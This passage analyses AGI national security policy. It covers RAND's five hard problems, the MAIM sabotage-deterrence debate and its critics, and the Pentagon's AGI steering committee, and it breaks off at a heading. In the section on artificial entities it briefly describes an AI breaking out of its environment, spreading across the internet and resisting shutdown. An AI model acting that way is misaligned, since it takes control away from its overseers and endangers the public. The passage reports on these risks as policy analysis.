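In February 2025, a month after SCSP asked for AGI moonshots, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a short paper that took no side on whether to race. It listed five problems that AGI could create for national security and proposed judging every strategy against all of them. Mitre directs RAND's division on global and emerging risks, and Predd is a senior engineer there. On March 25, Mitre presented the list to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in testimony with the same title (Mitre, 2025). He told the senators that experts disagreed sharply about when AGI might arrive, but that it was plausible enough to plan for. His definition of AGI covers both human-level and superhuman systems, including superintelligence.

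### The five problems

Mitre called a sudden and decisive new capability a "wonder weapon". His example is an AGI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to respond with its own cyberattack. Nuclear strategists used "splendid first strike" for an attack that destroys the other side's means of retaliation. The cyber version is weaker, since the enemy may still be able to retaliate with missiles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) draws on the RAND paper and on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays for more extreme examples, including defenses good enough to stop a nuclear attack.

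AGI might also shift power between countries gradually, as armies and economies adopt it. Mitre said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. He named three balances that AGI could upset: hiding versus finding, precision versus numbers, and central versus dispersed command. For example, if AI could sift sensor data well enough to track submarines, the countries that depend most on hidden submarines would lose the most. This weakens the usual argument for racing, because a country could build AGI first and still fall behind a rival that used it better.

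The danger from nonexperts is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step of making a dangerous weapon to someone who could not have worked it out alone. Mitre's example was malicious software. He granted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but said advances in related fields were making the practical work easier and AI agents might do some of it. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported that its newest models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which gave his argument some support.

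An AGI might also act independently enough to count as an "artificial entity", a participant in world affairs in its own right. Mitre described a system with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its closed environment and operates across the internet. If its goals differed from its operators', it could cause harm nobody intended. At the extreme, people would lose control of it because it would resist being turned off, for much the same reason Gladstone AI had given the State Department a year earlier.

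Instability can come before anyone has AGI. Mitre argued that what governments believe about a rival's progress and intentions could matter as much as the technology. A country that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might strike or start an arms buildup, as both superpowers feared during the Cold War. This problem would remain even if AGI were impossible, as long as enough officials believed it was possible.

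### A million programmers

Mitre opened by asking what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Eric Schmidt had used the same number in January to explain how a company might gain a temporary monopoly on innovation.

If the world has 30 million professional programmers, 300,000 of them are in the top 1 percent, so a company that added a million at that level would more than quadruple the supply. Mitre said that this could seriously disrupt the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace, but he did not say which side would gain. A million expert programmers could find flaws in the software that runs power grids and military networks, and they could also write the fixes. Attackers would probably have the advantage for the first few weeks, because they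 need only one flaw that still works, while defenders have to install each fix on every affected machine.

If officials ask the company to hold the model back while federal agencies repair their networks, that protects American systems and keeps the model away from criminals. But Beijing has read the same announcement and now has reason to think that a disabling cyber strike is weeks away. If the company instead releases the model at once, Chinese defenders can repair their networks too, which calms that fear, but anyone who wants help writing malicious software can also use the model. In either case, the company has to keep the model, which can do the work of a very large number of skilled programmers, from breaking out of its computers. Officials would also have to choose before they knew whether the claim was true.

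In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommended three kinds of preparation. National security officials should learn what current models can do, since private companies are building them. The government should experiment with military uses on secure networks with enough computing power. It should also write plans for events such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Mitre said the experiments should include looking for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". China could easily see that search as the bid for dominance he warned about when discussing instability, so the problems are hard to separate.

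### Scoring a policy against all five

Mitre called the list a "rubric" and suggested using it to evaluate the National Defense Strategy that the Pentagon was then starting to write. In a talk that June, summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse.

The table applies this to three policies: a national project to reach AGI as fast as possible, tighter limits on selling chips to China, and an agreement with China to cap the size of training runs. The scores are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

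| Problem | All-out national project | Tighter export controls | Negotiated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Helps, if the United States gets there first and nobody steals the result | Helps, as long as China cannot make enough chips itself | Helps if both comply; a cheat could gain a decisive lead |
| Shifts in power | Mixed: the project competes with ordinary users for chips and talent | Helps: Chinese forces and firms have less computing power to run AI | Little effect: both can go on adopting the AI they have |
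| Nonexperts with weapons | Mixed: secrecy limits access, but theft would spread the model | Little effect: capable models are already free to download | Helps only if it also covers releasing weights |
| Artificial entities | Hurts: less time for testing | Mixed: a longer lead allows care but does not require it | Helps: more time to learn how to control AI |
| Instability | Hurts: rivals have a reason to act early | Hurts: Beijing sees an attempt to hold it down | Helps, unless either side suspects cheating |

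The national project does well only on wonder weapons, roughly the danger the congressional commission had in mind in November 2024. The negotiated limit looks best, but mainly because most of its scores assume that each country can check on the other. Verification is the weakest part of the case for arms control, and doubts about whether it will work are a reason to lower the scores in the whole column.

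The exercise is more useful for improving a policy than for ranking several. A planner who wanted a national project could add mandatory safety tests, which would improve its score on artificial entities but slow the project down. Ranking policies is harder because the rubric doesn't weight the problems. Two people could fill in the table identically and still disagree about what to do if one expects a wonder weapon within two years and cares about little else, while the other expects AI to spread slowly and looks mainly at shifts in power.

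### Planning without a date

Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 on the assumption that AI able to replace or outdo people is technically credible. They do not commit to a date or a technical route, and they think the threshold for AGI may be unknowable. But they argue that assuming AGI will not come would leave the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

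A strategy built around one forecast can fail badly if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the government expects a single breakthrough in 2027, so it puts most of the country's chips into one project and drops its safety tests. If progress turns out to be gradual, the United States will have neglected the slower work of putting AI to use while China did that work. A government that prepared only for gradual change would have well-trained forces but no plan for a laboratory suddenly announcing a million AI programmers. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) therefore asks leaders to weigh competing strategies with humility and be ready to change them, since ideas that look unnecessary today may soon seem obvious.

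Some measures, such as protecting laboratories from theft and rehearsing for emergencies, make sense under nearly any forecast. The decision whether to race is harder to hedge, because a half-funded national project might alarm China as much as a fully funded one without producing much of a lead. So at some point officials have to act on a forecast despite its weaknesses.

### Where Washington and Beijing might cooperate

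Later in 2025 two other RAND researchers, Michael Chase and William Marcellino, applied the five problems to US-China relations. They argued that AGI could raise the risk of war and also give both governments reasons to reduce that risk. In passages quoted in a RAND newsletter, they wrote that some cooperation would probably leave both countries better off, but that it would take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" and that the groundwork was urgent.

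The room for cooperation between the United States and China differs across the five problems. It is largest on nonexperts and artificial entities, because a homemade virus or an escaped AI would threaten both populations and benefit neither government. Shifts in power are ordinary competition, which the two countries can pursue for decades without fighting. Wonder weapons are the most likely cause of a fight, since one side's success would leave the other exposed. Instability is the hardest to classify. Both governments would lose from a war that started by mistake, but to prevent one they would have to reassure each other, for example by showing how far along a project is, and so give away information they would rather keep. Even a shared danger doesn't lead to cooperation if only one side perceives it, as the Americans found in Geneva in 2024.

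CNAS (2026), a study published in August, divides the contest into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. It concludes that rivalry and the need for coordination will be in constant tension, and that policymakers should manage this tension instead of choosing unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation. The cusp is probably the most dangerous phase, because the country behind has little time left to act and the leader has the least reason to stop and talk. That is a good argument for starting talks before then. The study also warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct, observable event, in which case neither government would be sure which phase it was in.

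### One developer or many

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), by another RAND team, examines how the outcome might depend on the number of AGI developers. The team reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. They chose the scenarios for the size of their consequences, not their likelihood.

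| Outcome | Several developers | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its rivals gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the centralized scenarios, the United States or an adversary can gain a very large advantage. Decentralized development may lead to shared governance among several countries, or to disorder if nonstate groups become much more powerful. A national AGI project is a gamble on reaching the scenario called The New '90s, named for the decade after the Soviet collapse when the United States had no serious rival. But China could also concentrate its work in one project, and the loser of the race would then be much worse off.

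Pavel and colleagues call centralization a "crucial determinant" of the outcome, but their scenarios cannot establish that. They put all four outcomes in both columns of the grid, so knowing the number of developers does not tell a reader who ends up stronger. The scenarios do make a good case for the narrower claim that centralization raises the stakes.

### What RAND built on the list, and what critics say

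RAND later examined several of the problems in more detail. Its Day After AGI exercises include the rogue AI drill described earlier and a scenario called Two Moonshots. It addressed instability in a study of preventive attack, a mathematical model of the race and a strategy for withstanding a rival's success. In March 2026 Predd and colleagues reduced the aims of AGI strategy to two interdependent ones: a world in which people keep real control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between competing powers to build that world.

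One objection came from another RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), which argues that national security circles wrongly picture a sprint to a single AGI capability, when the real contest is a "marathon" to spread AI through the economy and government. Mitre and Predd's account of shifts in power also puts adoption ahead of invention, so the disagreement is about whether wonder weapons deserve as much space as the other problems on their list.

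Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, objects to the focus on AGI itself. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he calls it a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI when existing systems are already extremely good at some tasks and poor at others. In Mitre's own example, which supports Danzig, AI could upset the balance in cyberspace by programming very well, even if it could not manage a supply convoy or negotiate a contract. Officials who waited for AGI would then prepare too late. Participants in the Capitol meeting run by the Federation of American Scientists similarly concluded that the risks grow as systems reason better and act more independently, rather than beginning at a single milestone.

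The list also doesn't clearly cover an American company or official using AGI to take power at home, since all five problems concern foreign rivals, terrorists or the AI itself. A centralized national project would make such a takeover easier, so its scores above are probably too favorable.

An essay on Vandenbroeck's world affairs site criticizes Washington's interest in AGI more harshly. It warns against distorting American policy "by dashing for something that might not exist" and cites, among other examples, a bill from Senator Mike Rounds, who had chaired the hearing where Mitre testified.

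### The Pentagon's steering committee

Rounds introduced that bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), on July 31, four months after the hearing. It required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and defined AGI as systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The timing suggests that RAND had some influence, though the bill does not mention the five problems. House and Senate negotiators put a revised version into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on December 8. The act became law on December 18.

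The negotiators changed more than the name, which became the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Rounds had wanted a strategy for adopting AGI that considered purchase commitments and loan guarantees, tools that could have helped pay for a race. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), drops those tools and the definition of AGI. It adds risk mitigation and the ability of humans to override AI. The committee has six tasks:

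- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI
- assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI
- analyze what advanced AI would do to the Pentagon's own networks and to future commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting it with ethical, policy and technical safeguards
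- study the threat from adversaries' use of AI and develop ways to counter it

These tasks cover shifts in power well and address artificial entities through human override. Congress left out how China might react to the Pentagon's own pursuit of AGI, which is the part of the instability problem that matters most to the argument about racing.

The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the services. The law required the Pentagon to set it up by April 1, 2026, and requires it to meet at least once every three months. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The committee's authority ends on December 31, 2027.

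In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met, although the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements for later. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days, the sort of pressure they think the committee needs.

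Other signs suggest that the Pentagon is favoring speed. Hegseth declared in his January 2026 strategy that "speed wins", and a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its buying process so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. By contrast, a separate provision of the same defense act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing its AI models. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office overseeing responsible military use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office". The office's head sits on the steering committee, and its mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

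## March 2025: Eric Schmidt and co-authors propose deterrence by sabotage

In January 2025 Eric Schmidt called for "a national initiative" to reach AGI, but by the first week of March he was arguing that a government push for AI supremacy would provoke rivals to attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, so no state could expect such a bid to succeed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, whose clients include the Pentagon.

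The paper predicts that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. It recommends that governments make this standoff more stable and rely on it while AI improves. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation dangerous.

### Why a bid for dominance should fail

The argument has six steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence well before anyone else will either control it or fail to.
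2. If the state keeps control, it can dominate its rivals, because a system that out-invents every human scientist could produce decisive weapons and perhaps a way around their nuclear forces.
3. If the state loses control, the system endangers every country, including the rivals.
4. Rivals therefore face a threat to their survival in both cases.
5. They can act on that fear, because large AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect.
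6. So rivals will sabotage the project, the bid for dominance will fail, and a government that foresees this will not make one.

The third step gives rivals a reason to act that does not depend on American intentions. A Chinese leader who fully believed American promises could still doubt that American engineers would keep control of the AI.

The second step needs a large lead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any country would get one, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done by AI systems with no human involvement. If a recursion packed ten years of progress into one, a country that started three months early would make two and a half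 years of ordinary progress before its rival began.

Even a large lead in AI might not let a country neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads would probably survive an attempt to disable the rest. But the argument for deterrence by sabotage only requires rivals to fear domination, and that fear might be mistaken.

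The six steps also assume that the state under attack backs down. Delaney makes this a separate premise and puts a probability on each link, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it sets American AI back by at least six months, and if it succeeds, a 60 percent chance that Washington backs down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but the method is a useful check on confidence, because even someone who gave every link 80 percent would get only about even odds.

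### The ladder, and what keeps it stable

Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as a series of escalating steps. A state would start with espionage to learn how far a rival's project has got. It would then turn to covert operations, which might degrade a training run so that months of computing produce a model that works badly and the owner cannot tell why. Open cyberattacks on data centers come after that, and physical attacks on the buildings are a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines the same arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage" and adds that the threat alone may lead countries to police themselves.

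The stability of the standoff depends on how well each side understands the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to announce how they would respond to particular steps, and to reserve their gravest threats for recursive AI self-improvement. They would put large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They also want rivals to be able to monitor each other's projects, at first through spying and later through inspections, some AI-assisted, and checks on where chips are.

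Each side also has to remain able to sabotage the other's project, so governments should avoid fortifying data centers in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. The 1972 limits on missile defenses similarly kept each superpower vulnerable to the other's missiles.

### The other two parts of the strategy

Deterrence is meant for states and would not stop a terrorist group from using AI to make a virus. The paper therefore also proposes nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from such groups. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, laboratories would guard their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. The United States would make more of its own advanced chips to depend less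 on Taiwan, and would buy more AI-enabled weapons such as drones.

Nonproliferation and deterrence conflict, because a laboratory secure enough to keep out every thief would also keep out the foreign agencies that are supposed to watch it and, if necessary, sabotage it. Delaney concludes that a government that favors MAIM should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But lower security lets a rival steal the finished model, the danger Harris and Harris had stressed.

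### What Schmidt had said before

For years Schmidt publicly argued that the United States should compete harder. At a CNAS summit in November 2017 he said it needed to "get its act together" because China would catch up "extremely quickly" after about five years (TechYes, *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’*, 2017). In September 2020 he warned of China's "high-tech authoritarianism" (Vanian, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China’s “high-tech authoritarianism”*, 2020). Six months later, in its final report, the commission he chaired also called for the United States to compete harder.

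Schmidt (2022) had also warned in the journal Daedalus that military uses of AI "may disrupt the fundamental premises of nuclear deterrence". According to Fortune (2024), he told ABC News in December 2024 that giving a computer free rein to learn and act was "a dangerous point", and that someone had to be ready to shut down a system that could improve itself. In January 2025 he again urged the United States to win the AI race.

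In the March paper, Schmidt and his co-authors rejected a Manhattan Project for AGI because they expected it to provoke "hostile countermeasures" that would leave the United States less secure, as Nolan reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). According to Nolan, they preferred research spread widely among governments, companies and universities.

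By March, Schmidt had changed his prediction of how China would behave. Until January he had described a competitor that would try to develop AI faster, but now he described one that would try to sabotage whoever was ahead. His support for nonproliferation was also partly at odds with his January op-ed in the Washington Post, which urged investment in open-source AI to counter China's DeepSeek. Nobody can take back a powerful model once its weights are public, which makes nonproliferation harder.

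### Can rivals see the threshold coming?

RAND published the first detailed criticism on March 13. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that it would be very hard to know when a rival's project had become dangerous. A satellite can photograph a data center, but the photograph doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering routine questions. Each side would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which one bad intelligence report could set off an attack. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, added that a sudden jump in AI ability could catch a government unprepared.

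Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility makes war more likely, but blamed the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They said that spies would watch AI laboratories even if nobody had written the paper, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed warnings would reduce the danger. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections allow months or years, long enough to notice and respond.

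Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the problem exists without MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also treat sabotage as a normal response, which would make a mistaken estimate more dangerous. The remedy depends on inspections that don't yet exist, and verification was already the weakest part of the case for arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the fear of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. That may happen eventually, but it doesn't answer the objection for the years before then.

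### Vague red lines

A red line is a step that a government says will bring a response. AI development has few obvious places to draw one. Even a recursion happens gradually. A laboratory might let AI do half of its research this year, 80 percent next year and 95 percent the year after, with a person still approving the large decisions. Delaney notes that the leader could advance in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war.

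In their September answer, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" has too little meaning to serve as a threshold for threats. They say that a large number of AIs designing the next generation without human involvement would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would get an aircraft shot down and is more careful as a result.

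So vagueness alone doesn't defeat MAIM. But both governments know when a blackout or a stray fighter jet incident has happened, whereas a recursion could begin in secret, leaving the leader unsure where the line was and its rival unsure whether the leader had crossed it.

### Hardened and dispersed projects

Any state that fears sabotage will try to protect its project, perhaps by spreading training over many sites or putting computers underground. Rehman and colleagues argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also warned that an attack could come too late, because a state that already had superintelligence could use it to block the attack.

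Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the largest data centers cost billions of dollars and are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Protecting all three would take time and money that the project needs for research.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime, according to Asia Times (2026). The Modern War Institute at West Point now expects the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets. The strikes showed that data centers are easy to damage, which supports part of the case for deterrence by sabotage. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, since Iran was already at war and was hitting buildings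 close to its own coast.

Damage may also be temporary. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys half of it but leaves the factories intact. New deliveries would restore the stock to its old size in about seven months, or about eleven if the attack destroyed 90 percent. The government could also shorten the delay by giving its surviving chips to a single project. An attacker would have to destroy factories or keep bombing to hold a determined country back for longer.

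Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that sabotage will be possible for the next few years, but that may change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may improve surveillance and make covert sabotage harder. If projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, states could no longer rely on cheap, deniable interference, and deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes on another country.

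### Threats of attack and the risk of war

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive" and doubted that it would work. A government that halts its project loses it, just as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it risks little more by carrying on and might succeed.

The September answer is that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because the threat forces it to spend heavily on protection and gives it a reason to choose less dangerous methods. The same essay contains a stronger reply. If the gravest threats apply only to a recursion, a government that gives up the recursion keeps the rest of its AI industry, while one that continues risks a greater loss because its whole economy could be using the data centers that are attacked.

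Hendrycks and Khoja say the charge of coercion "mistakes self-defense for aggression", since the state seeking total dominance is the one threatening others. They expect people to accept this view, as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But if a country's laboratory was automating drug research, its government and voters would regard a foreign attack on the laboratory as unprovoked, and both countries could sincerely believe they were defending themselves.

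Hendrycks and Khoja also don't explain how to stop the escalation. If a rival hardens its data centers and ignores the milder attacks, they say, states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". By then most of the remaining options are physical attacks, and in the most important case the target country has nuclear weapons. Some people in Washington have already gone further than Schmidt and his co-authors, who keep physical attacks for last. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records one such proposal from that September and says it was widely criticized as reckless.

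### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other country's cities and population | The other country's AI project |
| When it would act | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
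| How visible the trigger is | Usually clear: a missile launch shows up within minutes, though false alarms have happened | Unclear: progress is gradual and happens inside computers |
| Whether a strike can be survived | Enough weapons survive to retaliate, so striking first gains nothing | The project must not survive, but the country does and can hit back |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because both sides knew the victim of a first strike would still retaliate with its submarines and missiles, making the strike futile. MAIM relies on first strikes that work, so it rewards whoever moves early.

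Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences but say they matter little. They write that they used MAD as a teaching aid, and that America's effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons is a closer comparison. Since MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, it doesn't matter if a victim can't prove who carried out the sabotage. They also claim less for MAIM than its name suggests, hoping it will hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states have something more verifiable.

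That answers critics who fault MAIM only for failing MAD's tests, but it does not answer Mazarr's point about first strikes. The Iranian comparison makes the problem clearer, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites other precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic program and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. In those cases too, strong countries were holding back weaker ones, whereas China and the United States would each be sabotaging a country that could destroy its cities.

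### Mazarr's alternative: restraint, assurance and resilience

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a race to superintelligence leads rational states toward conflict unless they cooperate. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, later proposed a strategy based on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through "a thousand incremental steps". An AI might become superhuman at programming years before it could master biology, and its discoveries would still need testing and factories. If so, rivals need not fear a single moment in which one country could seize permanent control.

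Mazarr worries more about a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, an attack on the power grid or a model that causes harm on its own. Bombing another country's data centers would not help with most of these. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as bioterrorism. American intelligence agencies would learn as much as possible about foreign AI, which Mazarr thinks will eventually matter more than reporting on foreign armies. The United States would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most importantly for Mazarr, it would make itself harder to hurt, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery, work on AI control, and data centers that are hidden, dispersed or hardened.

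"Superintelligence Strategy" advises nearly the opposite of that last measure. Mazarr argues that a well-protected AI industry removes the temptation to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja would take heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. They disagree largely about how fast AI will progress. If progress is slow, a rival can tolerate a protected American project because it has years to catch up. If AI that improves itself could produce dominance within a year, protection would force that rival to either submit or launch a much larger attack.

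Mazarr admits there is too little trust between Washington and Beijing for promises to be enough, and that leaders may act on a belief in sudden superintelligence even if it is false. His plan is weaker on the third step of the MAIM argument, because other countries would have no good way to stop a well-defended American project that was going out of control. Still, much of his plan would be useful under either forecast. Hospitals and power companies need better cybersecurity whether superintelligence takes one year or twenty, and a government could begin that work without China's agreement.

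### Schmidt since March 2025

Schmidt and Wang did not sign the September answer, so it is safest to attribute it to Hendrycks and his center. Schmidt later returned to the subject of competition. In July 2025 he called electricity the "natural limit" on superintelligence, and Smith (2025) reported in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* that he was concerned the United States was ill-equipped to deal with it. On December 11, Schmidt (2025) wrote in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* that AGI could shift the global balance of power and that the United States would stay ahead in 2026 only if it competed on all fronts.

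In that essay he also described China as following "a different path", aiming for 90 percent integration of AI across key sectors by 2030. This fits badly with the fourth step of the MAIM argument. A government that expects its greatest gains from using AI in factories is less likely to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, at least until something alarms it. Mazarr likewise finds that Chinese experts do not yet expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

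In an interview on March 24, 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt discussed a 92-gigawatt shortage of power for American data centers, competition with China's robot makers, and what he calls the "San Francisco consensus", the expectation that AI will begin improving itself within a few years. In their paper a year earlier, he and his co-authors had named fully autonomous AI research as the activity that rivals should threaten to stop.

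## 2025 and 2026: the case that the United States must win the race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought rivals would sabotage any American bid for AI dominance, but others in Washington thought the United States had to make one. Bill Drexel, who had co-written CNAS's 2024 study of AI catastrophes, made a detailed case for this in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025), concluding that the country must pursue "decisive technical superiority over China". That July, the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

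The strongest argument for racing is that AGI would give whoever controls it decisive military and economic power, which the Chinese government would use to coerce other countries. On this view, China would carry on even if the United States stopped, and an agreement to stop together wouldn't help because neither country could check that the other was keeping it. Proponents conclude that someone will build AGI first and that it should be the United States, which could use a large lead to slow down and make its systems safe.

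Anyone who accepts all five premises has little alternative to racing, but neither the Action Plan nor Drexel's report goes that far. Drexel expected AI progress to be "incremental and unfold over years rather than months", and wrote mostly about AI short of superintelligence. The Action Plan said that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" would gain economic and military benefits. It called for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI to allies, research on controlling AI, and government tests of frontier models, but it did not set a goal of reaching AGI. Both documents argue for staying ahead in AI, which a country can do without accepting extra risk to reach AGI first.

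### Decisive power in Chinese hands

J. Michael Waller of the Center for Security Policy, a hawkish Washington think tank, stated the most extreme form of the first premise in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*: "We can afford no peer competitor in AI." CIA director John Ratcliffe compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", according to a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

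The nuclear comparison only weakly supports the argument. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, doubts that coming second, or even fourth, in getting the bomb mattered as much in the Cold War as it would have in the Second World War. Drexel himself writes that America's decisive nuclear advantage was very short and ended in a long stalemate.

A short lead in AI may matter even less because armed forces are slow to adopt new technology. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" for this reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* predicts that adoption will decide which military wins.

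Cyber operations are the main exception. A model that finds flaws in software can be useful as soon as someone runs it. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is especially good at this, in April 2026, and by August the National Security Agency (NSA) was testing whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). A few months can therefore matter a great deal in this field, but that is far from showing that the first country to build AGI would dominate all the others.

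The premise about Chinese coercion has better support. Two Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, got into American power, water and communications networks during the Biden administration. In October 2025 Beijing announced controls on rare earths that would have affected factories around the world, then suspended them under a trade truce with Trump. Chinese AI could become another source of pressure. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This means that foreign customers would find it hard to switch suppliers.

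A government that already does these things would probably use AGI to do more of them. This explains why a Chinese AGI would be bad for the United States, but it doesn't show that racing is the best way to prevent one. People who want chip controls or a treaty often fear a Chinese AGI too.

### "What about China?"

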